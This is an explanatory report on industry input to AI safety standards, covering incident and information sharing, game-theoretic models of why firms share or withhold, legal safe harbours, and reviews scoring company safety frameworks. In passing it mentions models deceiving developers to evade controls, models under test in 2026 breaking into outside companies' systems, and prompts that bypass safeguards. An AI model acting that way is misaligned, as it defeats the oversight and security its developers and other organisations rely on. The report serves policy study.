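# Industry input to AI safety standards: implementation evidence, incident sharing and pilots of common standards

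## What companies know that standard-setters need

An AI safety standard is a written specification of what a developer should do, or measure, to keep an AI system from causing harm. Standards organisations, governments and industry bodies write these documents, but they depend for much of the practical knowledge they need on the few companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Staff at these companies know which tests detect a dangerous capability, which safeguards users get around and what has gone wrong. They also know roughly how much money and staff each precaution requires and how much delay it causes.

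In older fields, an engineer can often check a requirement against a drawing or a sample of material. Drafters of AI standards have less to check against. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, list stochastic behaviour (the same input can produce different outputs) and dependence on data among the features that make AI unusually hard to standardise. People mostly find out whether a safeguard works by running it, and the companies have done most of this.

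### Standards, codes and frameworks

Electropedia's entry *standard* (2013), part of an international vocabulary for engineers, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A note to the definition adds that standards should be based on science, technology and experience. In AI policy, people use the word more loosely, for any agreed specification of what to do or measure. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

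According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a harmonised standard is a European standard drafted at the Commission's request by expert committees of the recognised European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI). The Commission then checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a specification for quality management systems. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

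In the EU, a code of practice is a voluntary document that explains how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories can use the code to show compliance, but they do not get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a harmonised standard. The harmonised standards now in preparation cover high-risk AI systems, so the code is the closest thing Europe has to a harmonised standard for frontier models.

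Companies also write their own safety frameworks, which are published policies that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### From practice to clause

A practice usually becomes a clause in four steps: somebody does it, others copy it, drafters write it down, and a law or contract refers to it. The capability threshold has completed all four steps. It is a level of model ability at which a company promises stronger protections, such as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make a biological weapon.

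METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. Other companies then copied the approach. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the pledge that AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. By December 2025, nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's review contained capability thresholds.

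By then, drafters had written the practice down. Measure 4.1 of the EU code commits signatories to define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. *California SB 53* (2025, AGORA's copy), in force since January 2026, imposes a related duty, requiring large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds. METR prints both clauses beside excerpts from the company policies, and they are clearly similar, although that alone does not prove that the drafters borrowed from the companies. California's legislature did acknowledge drawing on industry practice. Its findings describe frameworks as an existing "industry best practice" and explain that voluntary publication was not enough because some developers' reporting was neither consistent nor sufficient.

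Under both texts, companies still choose where to set their thresholds, but having thresholds and explaining them has gone from a practice to a rule. This improves on copying alone, which had left gaps. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that signed the Seoul pledge, initially or later, but had published no framework. One of them, Mistral AI, has signed the EU code, which commits providers of the most advanced models to adopt a framework.

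Companies keep developing their safety practices after laws begin to require them. Anthropic, for example, now has a compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulation, but it also keeps its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary statement of what best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

Some clauses in AI safety standards originate outside AI companies. The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) as a voluntary code and intended it to feed into a global standard at ETSI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) observes that the EU code's measures on who inside a company is responsible for risk resemble practice in other safety-critical industries.

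### Three flows of information

Implementation evidence is practical information about whether a measure is feasible, what it costs and whether it works. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives a small example. Drawing on its work on outside testing, the company lists what a report on a frontier model needs to disclose: the system tested, the tools it could use and the software that ran the test, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. A drafter without testing experience might well leave out the tools or the resources, and two laboratories could then publish scores that nobody can compare. OpenAI also writes that testing by the American and British government institutes led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. The paper does not describe the improvements or give the cost of the testing, which are the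 details a drafter would want most.

Incident and risk information covers what has gone wrong or could go wrong. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring case in which a researcher finds a weakness that affects models from several developers and asks where to report it. Often the researcher had to report it in several places, each with its own form, because a company that receives a report does not by default pass it on to the others. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers fund to work on safety practice, have had a voluntary agreement to share such information since March 2025.

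The remaining flow of information is results from pilots, which are limited trials of a standard, form or test before, or in place of, general use. Longpre and colleagues piloted a common form for reporting flaws. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and had security researchers fill in the form for real flaws they had found earlier. People who file reports wanted few questions, while those who receive them wanted many. Developers explained that a model's name alone is of little use, because one model reaches the public in several versions and through many products, and engineers need to know which version and product a report concerns. The published form has six required fields and up to thirty in total, some of which appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant.

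### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* distinguishes the three terms in its title by timing, direction and purpose, though people often use them interchangeably. To see the differences, suppose intruders copy a frontier model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work.

After intruders steal a model's weights, the company's security team shuts them out, traces how they got in and repairs the damage. This is incident response, and it takes hours or days. The company may also warn other developers about the intruders' method, which is a form of information sharing, a continuing and usually voluntary exchange in which companies both give and receive information. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a defined kind of event has happened. California's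 SB 53 allows 15 days for it, or 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" under that law only if it results in death or bodily injury. Otherwise, California doesn't require the company to report the theft, and other developers will hear of it only if the company chooses to tell them.

The Forum thinks voluntary channels are generally better for events below the legal threshold. It argues that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of advantage, and that very broad reporting duties would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones. Both points are reasonable, but the Forum's funders would have to carry out the reporting, and the Forum itself has no role in mandatory reporting, as it told a US government workshop (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). To reduce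 companies' fear of reporting, the EU code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing (Future of Life Institute, *Safety & Security Chapter*).

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

The OECD paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm, including a near miss. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as a condition or behaviour that would allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, so a flaw can exist without any event having occurred.

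If a prompt can get past a model's safeguards, for example, that is a flaw, and a researcher who tells the developer about it has filed a flaw report. When a criminal uses the prompt to prepare an attack on a hospital's network, the result is a near miss if the hospital's defences hold and an incident if the network goes down.

Legal definitions don't follow these distinctions. California's law leaves out many events that the OECD would call incidents, such as the theft of a model that costs its owner money but injures nobody. Yet it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, even if nobody is harmed, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A count of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses. The same is true of any judgement on the 2026 episodes in which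 models under test broke into outside companies' systems.

### The interested expert

The companies that know most about a safety measure also gain or lose from how the standard is worded. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed, and that without a law competition might push developers to cut back their safety programmes. Legislators can use the first statement as evidence that the practices are feasible, and the second as a market participant's warning that voluntary practice may not last. But a company would make the same two statements if it wanted a rule that required little change from it but constrained its rivals. Anthropic also asked for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about tests and safeguards. That counts somewhat against this motive, though the company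 says it already publishes such material.

OpenAI is in a similar position. It helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications for outside assessors checking AI systems against standards. OpenAI's own models are obvious candidates for such checks.

If drafters exclude the companies, they risk writing clauses that nobody can carry out or requiring tests that miss the danger. If they rely on the companies for everything, they may end up describing what the companies already do. EU law tries to manage this through procedure. Article 40 of the AI Act, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, calls for "a balanced representation of interests" among participants in standardisation. Outsiders can judge that balance only if they can see the process, and in November 2026 the European Ombudsman, which investigates maladministration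 in EU institutions, was still pressing for that transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Judging pilots and other evidence

A pilot partly avoids the problem, because it replaces a company's opinion of a measure with a record of what happened when people tried it. The record's value depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Was the pilot finished? An announcement proves only that somebody intended a trial.
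2. Were its results comparable across participants? If each company ran its own version, drafters cannot tell a difficult requirement from a badly run trial.
3. Did it change the standard? An unchanged text may mean that the draft was sound, or that nobody used the results.
4. Did use continue afterwards? A motivated team can keep almost any procedure going for a few weeks, and the running costs show up later.

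The trial of the FLARE-AI form does well on the first and third criteria, because the form's developers completed it and documented the changes they made. The results are harder to compare, since each researcher reported a different flaw. It is too early to judge continued use, as the 2026 paper presents an early demonstration version and commitments from organisations willing to receive reports.

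There have been few pilots, so most of what is known about industry input comes from other kinds of evidence. Theory, mostly from economics and law, can predict when a company gains by keeping quiet, but somebody still has to check whether companies behave that way. Reviews of company documents are good evidence of what companies have promised. METR found accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but the documents can't show whether a board has ever used those provisions to stop a release. Drafting records can show who took part and which comments went into the text, but much less often why the drafters accepted them.

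Almost all the evidence about private exchange between companies comes from the participants themselves. The Forum reports that sharing among its members has led to concrete safety improvements, but it does not name one. Incident records prove that a type of failure can happen, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because the count also depends on people's willingness to report. California also limits public access to incident reports, which it exempts from its public records law. It will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027. A case report on a single event can examine causes in much more depth, but the company involved often writes it.

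Other industries have the longest records of incident reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical fields, and such comparisons can show which arrangements people kept using and which they abandoned. Applying these lessons to AI takes some care because the OECD and California do not yet define an AI incident the same way, whereas airlines and their regulators rarely disagree about what counts as a plane crash.

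## Why companies share or withhold safety information

A company that finds a way around its own model's safeguards often has reason to think rivals' models have the same weakness. It can fix its model and keep quiet, or warn the others. Since the early 2000s, economists have studied a similar choice in computer security, where competing firms face the same attackers. Much of their work predicts that firms will share less than would be best for them as a group.

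### Gains and risks

The most direct benefit of sharing safety information is receiving it from other companies in return. A company that learns of an attack on a rival can fix the same vulnerability in its own systems without having to discover it itself. It also benefits if its own warning prevents a disaster at another AI developer, since that disaster could turn customers and legislators against the whole industry. Companies that give evidence to the people writing rules also have a better chance of influencing them.

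*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four risks for developers that report safety information. Competitors may exploit commercially sensitive details, bad publicity may hurt the business, the report may expose the company to legal liability, and competitors may not take the same risks in return. In cybersecurity, companies also fear breaking privacy or antitrust law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing*. Some findings are also dangerous to share. A precise account of how a model helped a tester design a pathogen would be useful to other developers, but also to anyone who wanted to repeat it.

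Few people in the field seem to doubt that sharing safety information is valuable. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important priority for AI security. But each company can get most of the benefits without contributing.

### A worked example

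The numbers in this example are invented. Six AI companies each make one safety finding per round. A company loses c = 3 when it shares a finding with the other five, counting legal risk, lost advantage and staff time, and gains b = 1 from each finding it receives. Companies value a gain in the next round at 0.9 of the same gain now.

Suppose first that there is only one round. If all six companies share, each gains 5 from the others' findings and loses 3 by sharing its own, for a net gain of 2. A company that withholds while the other five share keeps the full 5. If nobody else shares, a company gets 0 by withholding and −3 by sharing. Withholding is better by 3 whatever the others do, so nobody shares and every company gets 0, although each would gain 2 if all six shared.

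Repetition can change this. Suppose that the others always detect withholding and permanently exclude the company responsible. A company that keeps sharing gets 2 + (0.9 × 2) + (0.9² × 2) and so on, which adds up to 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. A company that withholds gets 5 once and nothing afterwards, so it does better to share. To find the highest cost at which sharing lasts, compare the two payoffs in general terms:

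(5b − c) / (1 − 0.9) ≥ 5b

Multiplying both sides by 0.1 gives 5b − c ≥ 0.5b, or c ≤ 0.9 × 5 × b = 4.5. A cost of 3 is well below that limit.

Now suppose the others detect withholding only with probability p. Withholding once saves the company 3 today. If the others detect it, the company loses all future sharing, which is worth 20 from the next round, or 0.9 × 20 = 18 today. Sharing lasts only if the expected loss is at least equal to the saving, so 18p ≥ 3 and p must be at least one in six.

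*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. In the model, the threat of a future race can lead both firms to hold back now. This restraint is harder to sustain when each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

The pessimistic one-round result holds even when sharing is free. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that can share security knowledge at no charge. Each decides how much to spend on security and how much of its knowledge to share. Enforced sharing lowers both firms' total costs, but when the firms choose for themselves, the only equilibrium is no sharing. A firm that receives its partner's knowledge spends less on its own security and so has less to share in return, which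 means each firm does better by keeping its knowledge to itself.

Even enforced sharing does not always make firms more secure. In one of Gordon and colleagues' numerical examples, a firm responds to its partner's help by cutting its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises slightly, from about 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose.

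*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. In its model, customers trust a firm more when they know that it learns from a competitor's security work. Sharing by one firm then encourages the other to share more and invest more in security. This effect is strongest between close rivals, partly because sharing softens price competition. But if one firm's sharing doesn't raise demand for the other's product, neither firm shares anything. Even when it does, the cost of leaks keeps firms from sharing everything. The assumption about trust is plausible for AI risks that customers associate with the whole industry, but less so for an embarrassing failure at one company.

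### What the example leaves out

Unlike the six identical companies in the example, real developers differ in size and skill. If the most advanced company already knows much of what the others discover, each finding might be worth only 0.5 to it. It would then gain 2.5 per round but lose 3, so it would leave the group even if detection were certain.

Exclusion also hurts the companies that stay. After one expulsion, the five remaining members each receive four findings, and sharing can continue at any cost up to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. After a second, the limit falls to 2.7, below the actual cost of 3, and sharing collapses. The group may also expel the wrong company, since one that found nothing in a given round looks much like one that is hiding something. A company can also cheat less obviously by submitting trivial findings and withholding the important ones.

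Repeated interaction does not guarantee that companies will share safety information. If each company expects the others to withhold, withholding is still its best choice, however reliably companies can detect it. Companies need some reason to believe that the others will start sharing.

The value of 1 per finding covers only the benefit to the company that receives it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, which weakens companies' incentives to reduce them. For society, sharing could therefore be well worth the cost even when it costs more than 4.5 and the companies would rationally abandon it.

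### When a warning reveals progress

The example also assumes that sharing harms a company by a fixed amount, but the harm can depend on what rivals infer from a report. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned of the danger from the announcement, and competitors learned that Anthropic had a model capable of finding such vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) uses the episode to introduce a model of this problem, but notes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

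In Ding's model, a laboratory with proof of a dangerous capability decides whether to publish a warning. The warning helps defenders, but a rival may take it as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and respond by speeding up its own research. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this, so it treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence that the laboratory is ahead, even though it fully believes the warning about the danger.

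In Ding's numerical illustration, which also uses made-up values, the effect of rewarding reporting depends on the size of the reward. With a moderate reward, among laboratories that have a dangerous finding, 18% of the advanced ones and 28% of the others report it. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings, and the probability of an accident falls slightly. With a larger reward, the reporting rates rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings. If a laboratory's only reason to report is to avoid a shared accident, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in this model, because the laboratory wouldn't otherwise accept the disadvantages of reporting.

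When Ding adds a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings, at the moderate reward, the share of public warnings that cause the rival to speed up drops from 61% to about 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold. The figures depend on the chosen values, but they suggest that who receives a report can matter as much as how many companies file one.

### Confidentiality and neutral intermediaries

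In the six-company example, confidentiality lowers the cost of sharing. If the cost falls from 3 to 2, each company gains 3 per round from continued sharing, so future sharing is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 to it. The group then needs to detect withholding only about 7% of the time (2 in 27). But complete anonymity would also make withholding harder to detect, and the group can't exclude a company for withholding if it doesn't know who contributed. A neutral intermediary can avoid this problem by recording who sent each report and removing the names before passing it on.

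Kolt and colleagues propose a similar division in their plan to raise awareness of risks, improve companies' practices and give governments a clearer view of the technology. Governments would receive the most information, including details of current and planned training runs. Other developers and independent experts would learn about risks, incidents, near misses and safeguards, but not about how a company builds its models. They could get anonymised versions of damaging reports, while governments with good security would see the names.

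Under the proposal, only developers that contribute information would receive it. This reciprocity rule is a form of exclusion and has the same problem, since it is hard to tell whether a developer that reports nothing has nothing to report or is withholding information. To get companies started, Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit together in advance, possibly with each paying a deposit that is returned in stages as long as it takes part in good faith.

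Sharing has practical difficulties, several of which the paper acknowledges. Readers may be able to guess a company's identity from the tests it ran, and the line between a safety technique and a commercial secret is often unclear. The arrangement also depends on recipients keeping secrets, because an intermediary that leaks makes sharing riskier for everyone who uses it. Gal-Or and Ghose recount how a security firm cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting internet security problems, in 2003. The firm claimed that CERT had passed its vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors.

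### Safe harbours and antitrust

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people who report or share information from some of the legal consequences. Aviation has one for certain people who file reports. In the example, a safe harbour removes part of the legal risk of sharing. Kolt and colleagues want one for AI developers who take part in their scheme.

A US law already gives companies a safe harbour for sharing cybersecurity information. According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the law limits companies' liability for sharing information about threats and defences, exempts that information from public records requests and preserves legal privileges. It would probably cover a warning about how intruders tried to steal a model's weights, but a finding that a model deceives its testers falls much less clearly within its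 scope.

The law's recent history shows that a safe harbour also needs to last. The law expired on 30 September 2025, returned on 12 November and lapsed again for several days in early 2026. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) observes that short renewals and lapses make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. A further stopgap runs only until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

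In the example, this kind of uncertainty can make sharing much harder to sustain. Suppose that sharing costs 3 with a safe harbour and 5 without one, which is above the limit of 4.5. If companies expect a 20% chance each round that the protection will disappear for good, the weight on the next round falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The required chance of detection then rises from 17% to 58%. Real lapses have been temporary, so the true effect should be smaller, though in the same direction.

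Antitrust law also makes sharing riskier because it restricts agreements between competitors. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that US courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. Courts would normally apply this more lenient rule to an exchange of safety findings, provided that the companies leave out matters such as prices. A contract to pause development whenever one company's model fails a safety test is much riskier, because it looks like an agreement to restrict output. A company faces little antitrust risk if it pauses entirely on its own or because the law requires it.

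Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter useful cooperation, even if the companies would win. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the law permits. The punishment in the example could itself raise antitrust questions, because it involves competitors agreeing to shut out another company. A published reciprocity rule that applies equally to everyone would be easier to defend than a private vote.

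### Legal duties

In the example, a legal duty to report would add a fine for withholding. Suppose the chance of detection is one in ten, which is too low for exclusion alone to work. The expected loss from exclusion is 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, while withholding saves 3. A fine of 12 makes up the difference, because it adds an expected loss of 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. If there were no future sharing to lose, the fine would have to be 30. The refundable payment that Kolt and colleagues suggest could have the same effect without a law, if a company forfeited 12 when caught.

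Either way, someone still has to catch a company that withholds a finding. A duty to disclose can also reduce the number of findings, because, as Kolt and colleagues warn, it may deter some developers from testing rigorously. The example excludes this possibility by giving every company one finding per round. Publication creates another problem in Ding's model. If the law required laboratories to publish every dangerous finding, rivals could no longer assume that the most advanced laboratories were keeping quiet. With Ding's numbers, rivals would then speed up after every published warning. This favours confidential reports to an authority, at least for findings that reveal a lot about a laboratory's progress.

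Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for its partner's actual losses and paying it a fixed subsidy in return, so that withholding useful knowledge costs the firm money. The solution is elegant, but someone must measure those losses and estimate what they would have been under ideal behaviour, which nobody can do with much confidence for rare AI disasters.

### Strict rules and vague rules

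Companies face a similar free-rider problem when they help write standards. Suppose documenting how well a test works costs a company 3 units, and the better standard is worth 1 unit to each of the six companies. The company that does the work loses 2 units, so it would rather leave the job to another company. But if taking part also lets it shape the wording in a way worth 3 units to it, it gains 1. The companies that send experts to drafting meetings are therefore likely to be those with the most at stake in the text.

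The wording a company wants depends partly on its rivals. It wants a strict rule most when it already complies and they don't. Imagine a clause that requires an outside test of every model before release. A company that already runs such tests might spend $1 million on extra paperwork, while its rivals would have to delay their releases. If the delay brings the company customers worth $4 million, it gains $3 million from the clause. If its rivals already run the tests too, it wins no customers and loses $1 million. This mechanism underlies some critics' view, mentioned by Fudenberg and Koh, that government intervention to slow AI development could mainly protect incumbents.

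A company that doesn't yet comply will usually prefer vague wording, such as a requirement for "appropriate testing". A company that complies today but expects to change its methods may also prefer it. But when the wording is vague, a company cannot be sure that a regulator will accept its interpretation. The most attractive rule for a company is often one that is precise and easy to meet, especially where following the text brings legal protection, as it does with a European harmonised standard.

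Companies can help drafters write a better standard even when they withhold some of what they know. Suppose one test catches 60% of dangerous models, another catches 80% but costs each company five times as much, and only the companies have tried either. Drafters working alone might choose a third test that catches almost nothing. With the companies' help, they will probably choose the 60% test. But the companies have little reason to mention the 80% test, and they can leave it out without saying anything false.

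Disagreement between companies can reveal such omissions. If one company already uses the better test, it will gladly tell the drafters about it, since the cost would fall on its competitors. If the test is expensive for all of them, none has a reason to mention it, and inviting more companies won't help. Drafters then need someone outside the industry who knows that the test exists. The proposal by Kolt and colleagues would help by giving independent experts the same information about risks and safeguards as the participating developers.

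## What outside reviews of company documents show

Drafters can start checking what a company tells them by reading what it has already published. Besides safety frameworks, many developers publish model reports, or system cards, which each describe one model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Several groups of researchers have reviewed these documents, some to find passages that match a proposed rule and others to grade the companies.

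### From company documents to the EU code

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for precedents for each safety and security measure in the third draft of the EU code. They searched frameworks, model reports and similar documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

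This makes it harder for a company to argue that the code's measures are unheard of. But a relevant passage can still commit a company to much less than the measure would, and the researchers warn against treating their matches as signs of legal compliance. The documents and the code may also have influenced each other, since companies knew that EU rules were coming when they wrote some of the documents.

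Model specifications, documents that set out how a developer intends a model to behave, are a practice whose path into the EU code is unusually easy to follow. In May 2023, Anthropic published 58 principles for its Claude models, which it called a constitution. OpenAI followed in May 2024 with its Model Spec, which ranks OpenAI's own basic rules above a developer's instructions, and those above a user's. OpenAI had published two more versions by the time the final EU code appeared in July 2025.

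Measure 7.1 of the code commits signatories to include a specification in their reports to regulators. The specification must cover the principles the model should follow, how the model should rank different principles and instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) places this clause beside the companies' own documents. The part on ranking instructions closely resembles the central idea of OpenAI's Model Spec, and the clause mentions the common name "model specification". The drafters therefore knew of the practice, but the wording doesn't show whether they worked from a particular company's version.

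The clause has not led every signatory to publish a specification. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no detailed public specification from Google DeepMind, xAI or Mistral, although all three are bound by the code's safety chapter. They may still be complying, because the code calls for disclosure to regulators, not the public. Meta, which declined to sign the code, has promised in its own framework to publish one.

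### Marks for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets a much higher bar than precedent. It compares the twelve published frameworks with what industries such as nuclear power and aviation expect. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. Their 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm promise.

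Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are deliberately ambitious, as the researchers acknowledge. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion would score 54%, which is a more useful figure for someone drafting a standard.

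The imaginary company would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%, so drafters of a clause on board oversight or outside audits have decent examples to copy, even though few companies have adopted them. It would score only 39% on risk analysis. No framework scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as the highest acceptable success rate for attempts to get around them, so drafters who want such a number will have to look elsewhere.

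Copying the best provisions may be hard because nobody has shown that one company could carry them all out together. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores come from companies outside the five that the researchers consider leaders in model capability. The researchers note that a company with less capable models may find it easier to make ambitious promises because it faces less pressure to act on them. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

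Companies also change their frameworks after publishing them. In February 2025, xAI promised in its framework to notify law enforcement immediately in certain situations, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one warning sign as an AI system substantially speeding up AI research, for example to twice the pace of 2020–2024, and later dropped the number. Anthropic relaxed the insider-threat requirements in one of its security standards a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard.

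The companies may have made some of these changes because of what they learned from experience, which is the kind of evidence that drafters need. But without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether a company learned something or is just backing away from a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic did publish extensive reasons when it removed its promise to pause development unilaterally.

Under California's SB 53, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Companies therefore have a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to commit to less in them.

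A company's practices can fall short of its published commitments or exceed them. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model report, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. Another company might have excellent internal procedures but describe them in two vague sentences. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks at face value, so their method underrates a company that does more than it writes and overrates one that does less. Companies also get more credit for having a process than for its quality. For example, a company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful.

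### The 2023 White House commitments

The clearest attempt to check companies' conduct against their promises concerns an older set of pledges, the eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign in 2023. The commitments cover matters such as testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each worded from the original text, and looks for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

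The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. This doesn't prove that membership improved companies' conduct, because the members include the leading developers of advanced models, and the commitments suit them better than they suit companies that mostly build on other people's models.

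Companies did worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic indicated that it had a programme to detect insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and access controls.

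A zero here means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and doesn't show that a company leaves its weights unprotected. One of the eight commitments covered public reporting, but the companies had not promised to publish how they met the other seven. High scores can also mislead. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. Among the eight companies that did make them, the average was 84%.

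The commitments were also vague, which made scoring difficult. For instance, it was unclear what a company must do to "protect children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for working with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or 76%. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. The full team settled the 117 disagreements by discussion.

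Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed anything, because a company could have been doing the same things before it signed. To make future pledges easier to check, the researchers propose that companies report publicly, six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. They also want each commitment to state what evidence would count as meeting it, which a good standard would do from the start.

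### Different scores for the same company

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in its Summer 2026 index. It gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, using public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. Anthropic had the highest average, 2.66 on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3, and Mistral had the lowest, 0.33.

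The table compares companies that appear in at least two of the three scoring studies and have published a safety framework.

| Company | White House commitments | Safety framework | Summer 2026 index (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
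| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| xAI | not a signatory | 16% | 0.65 |

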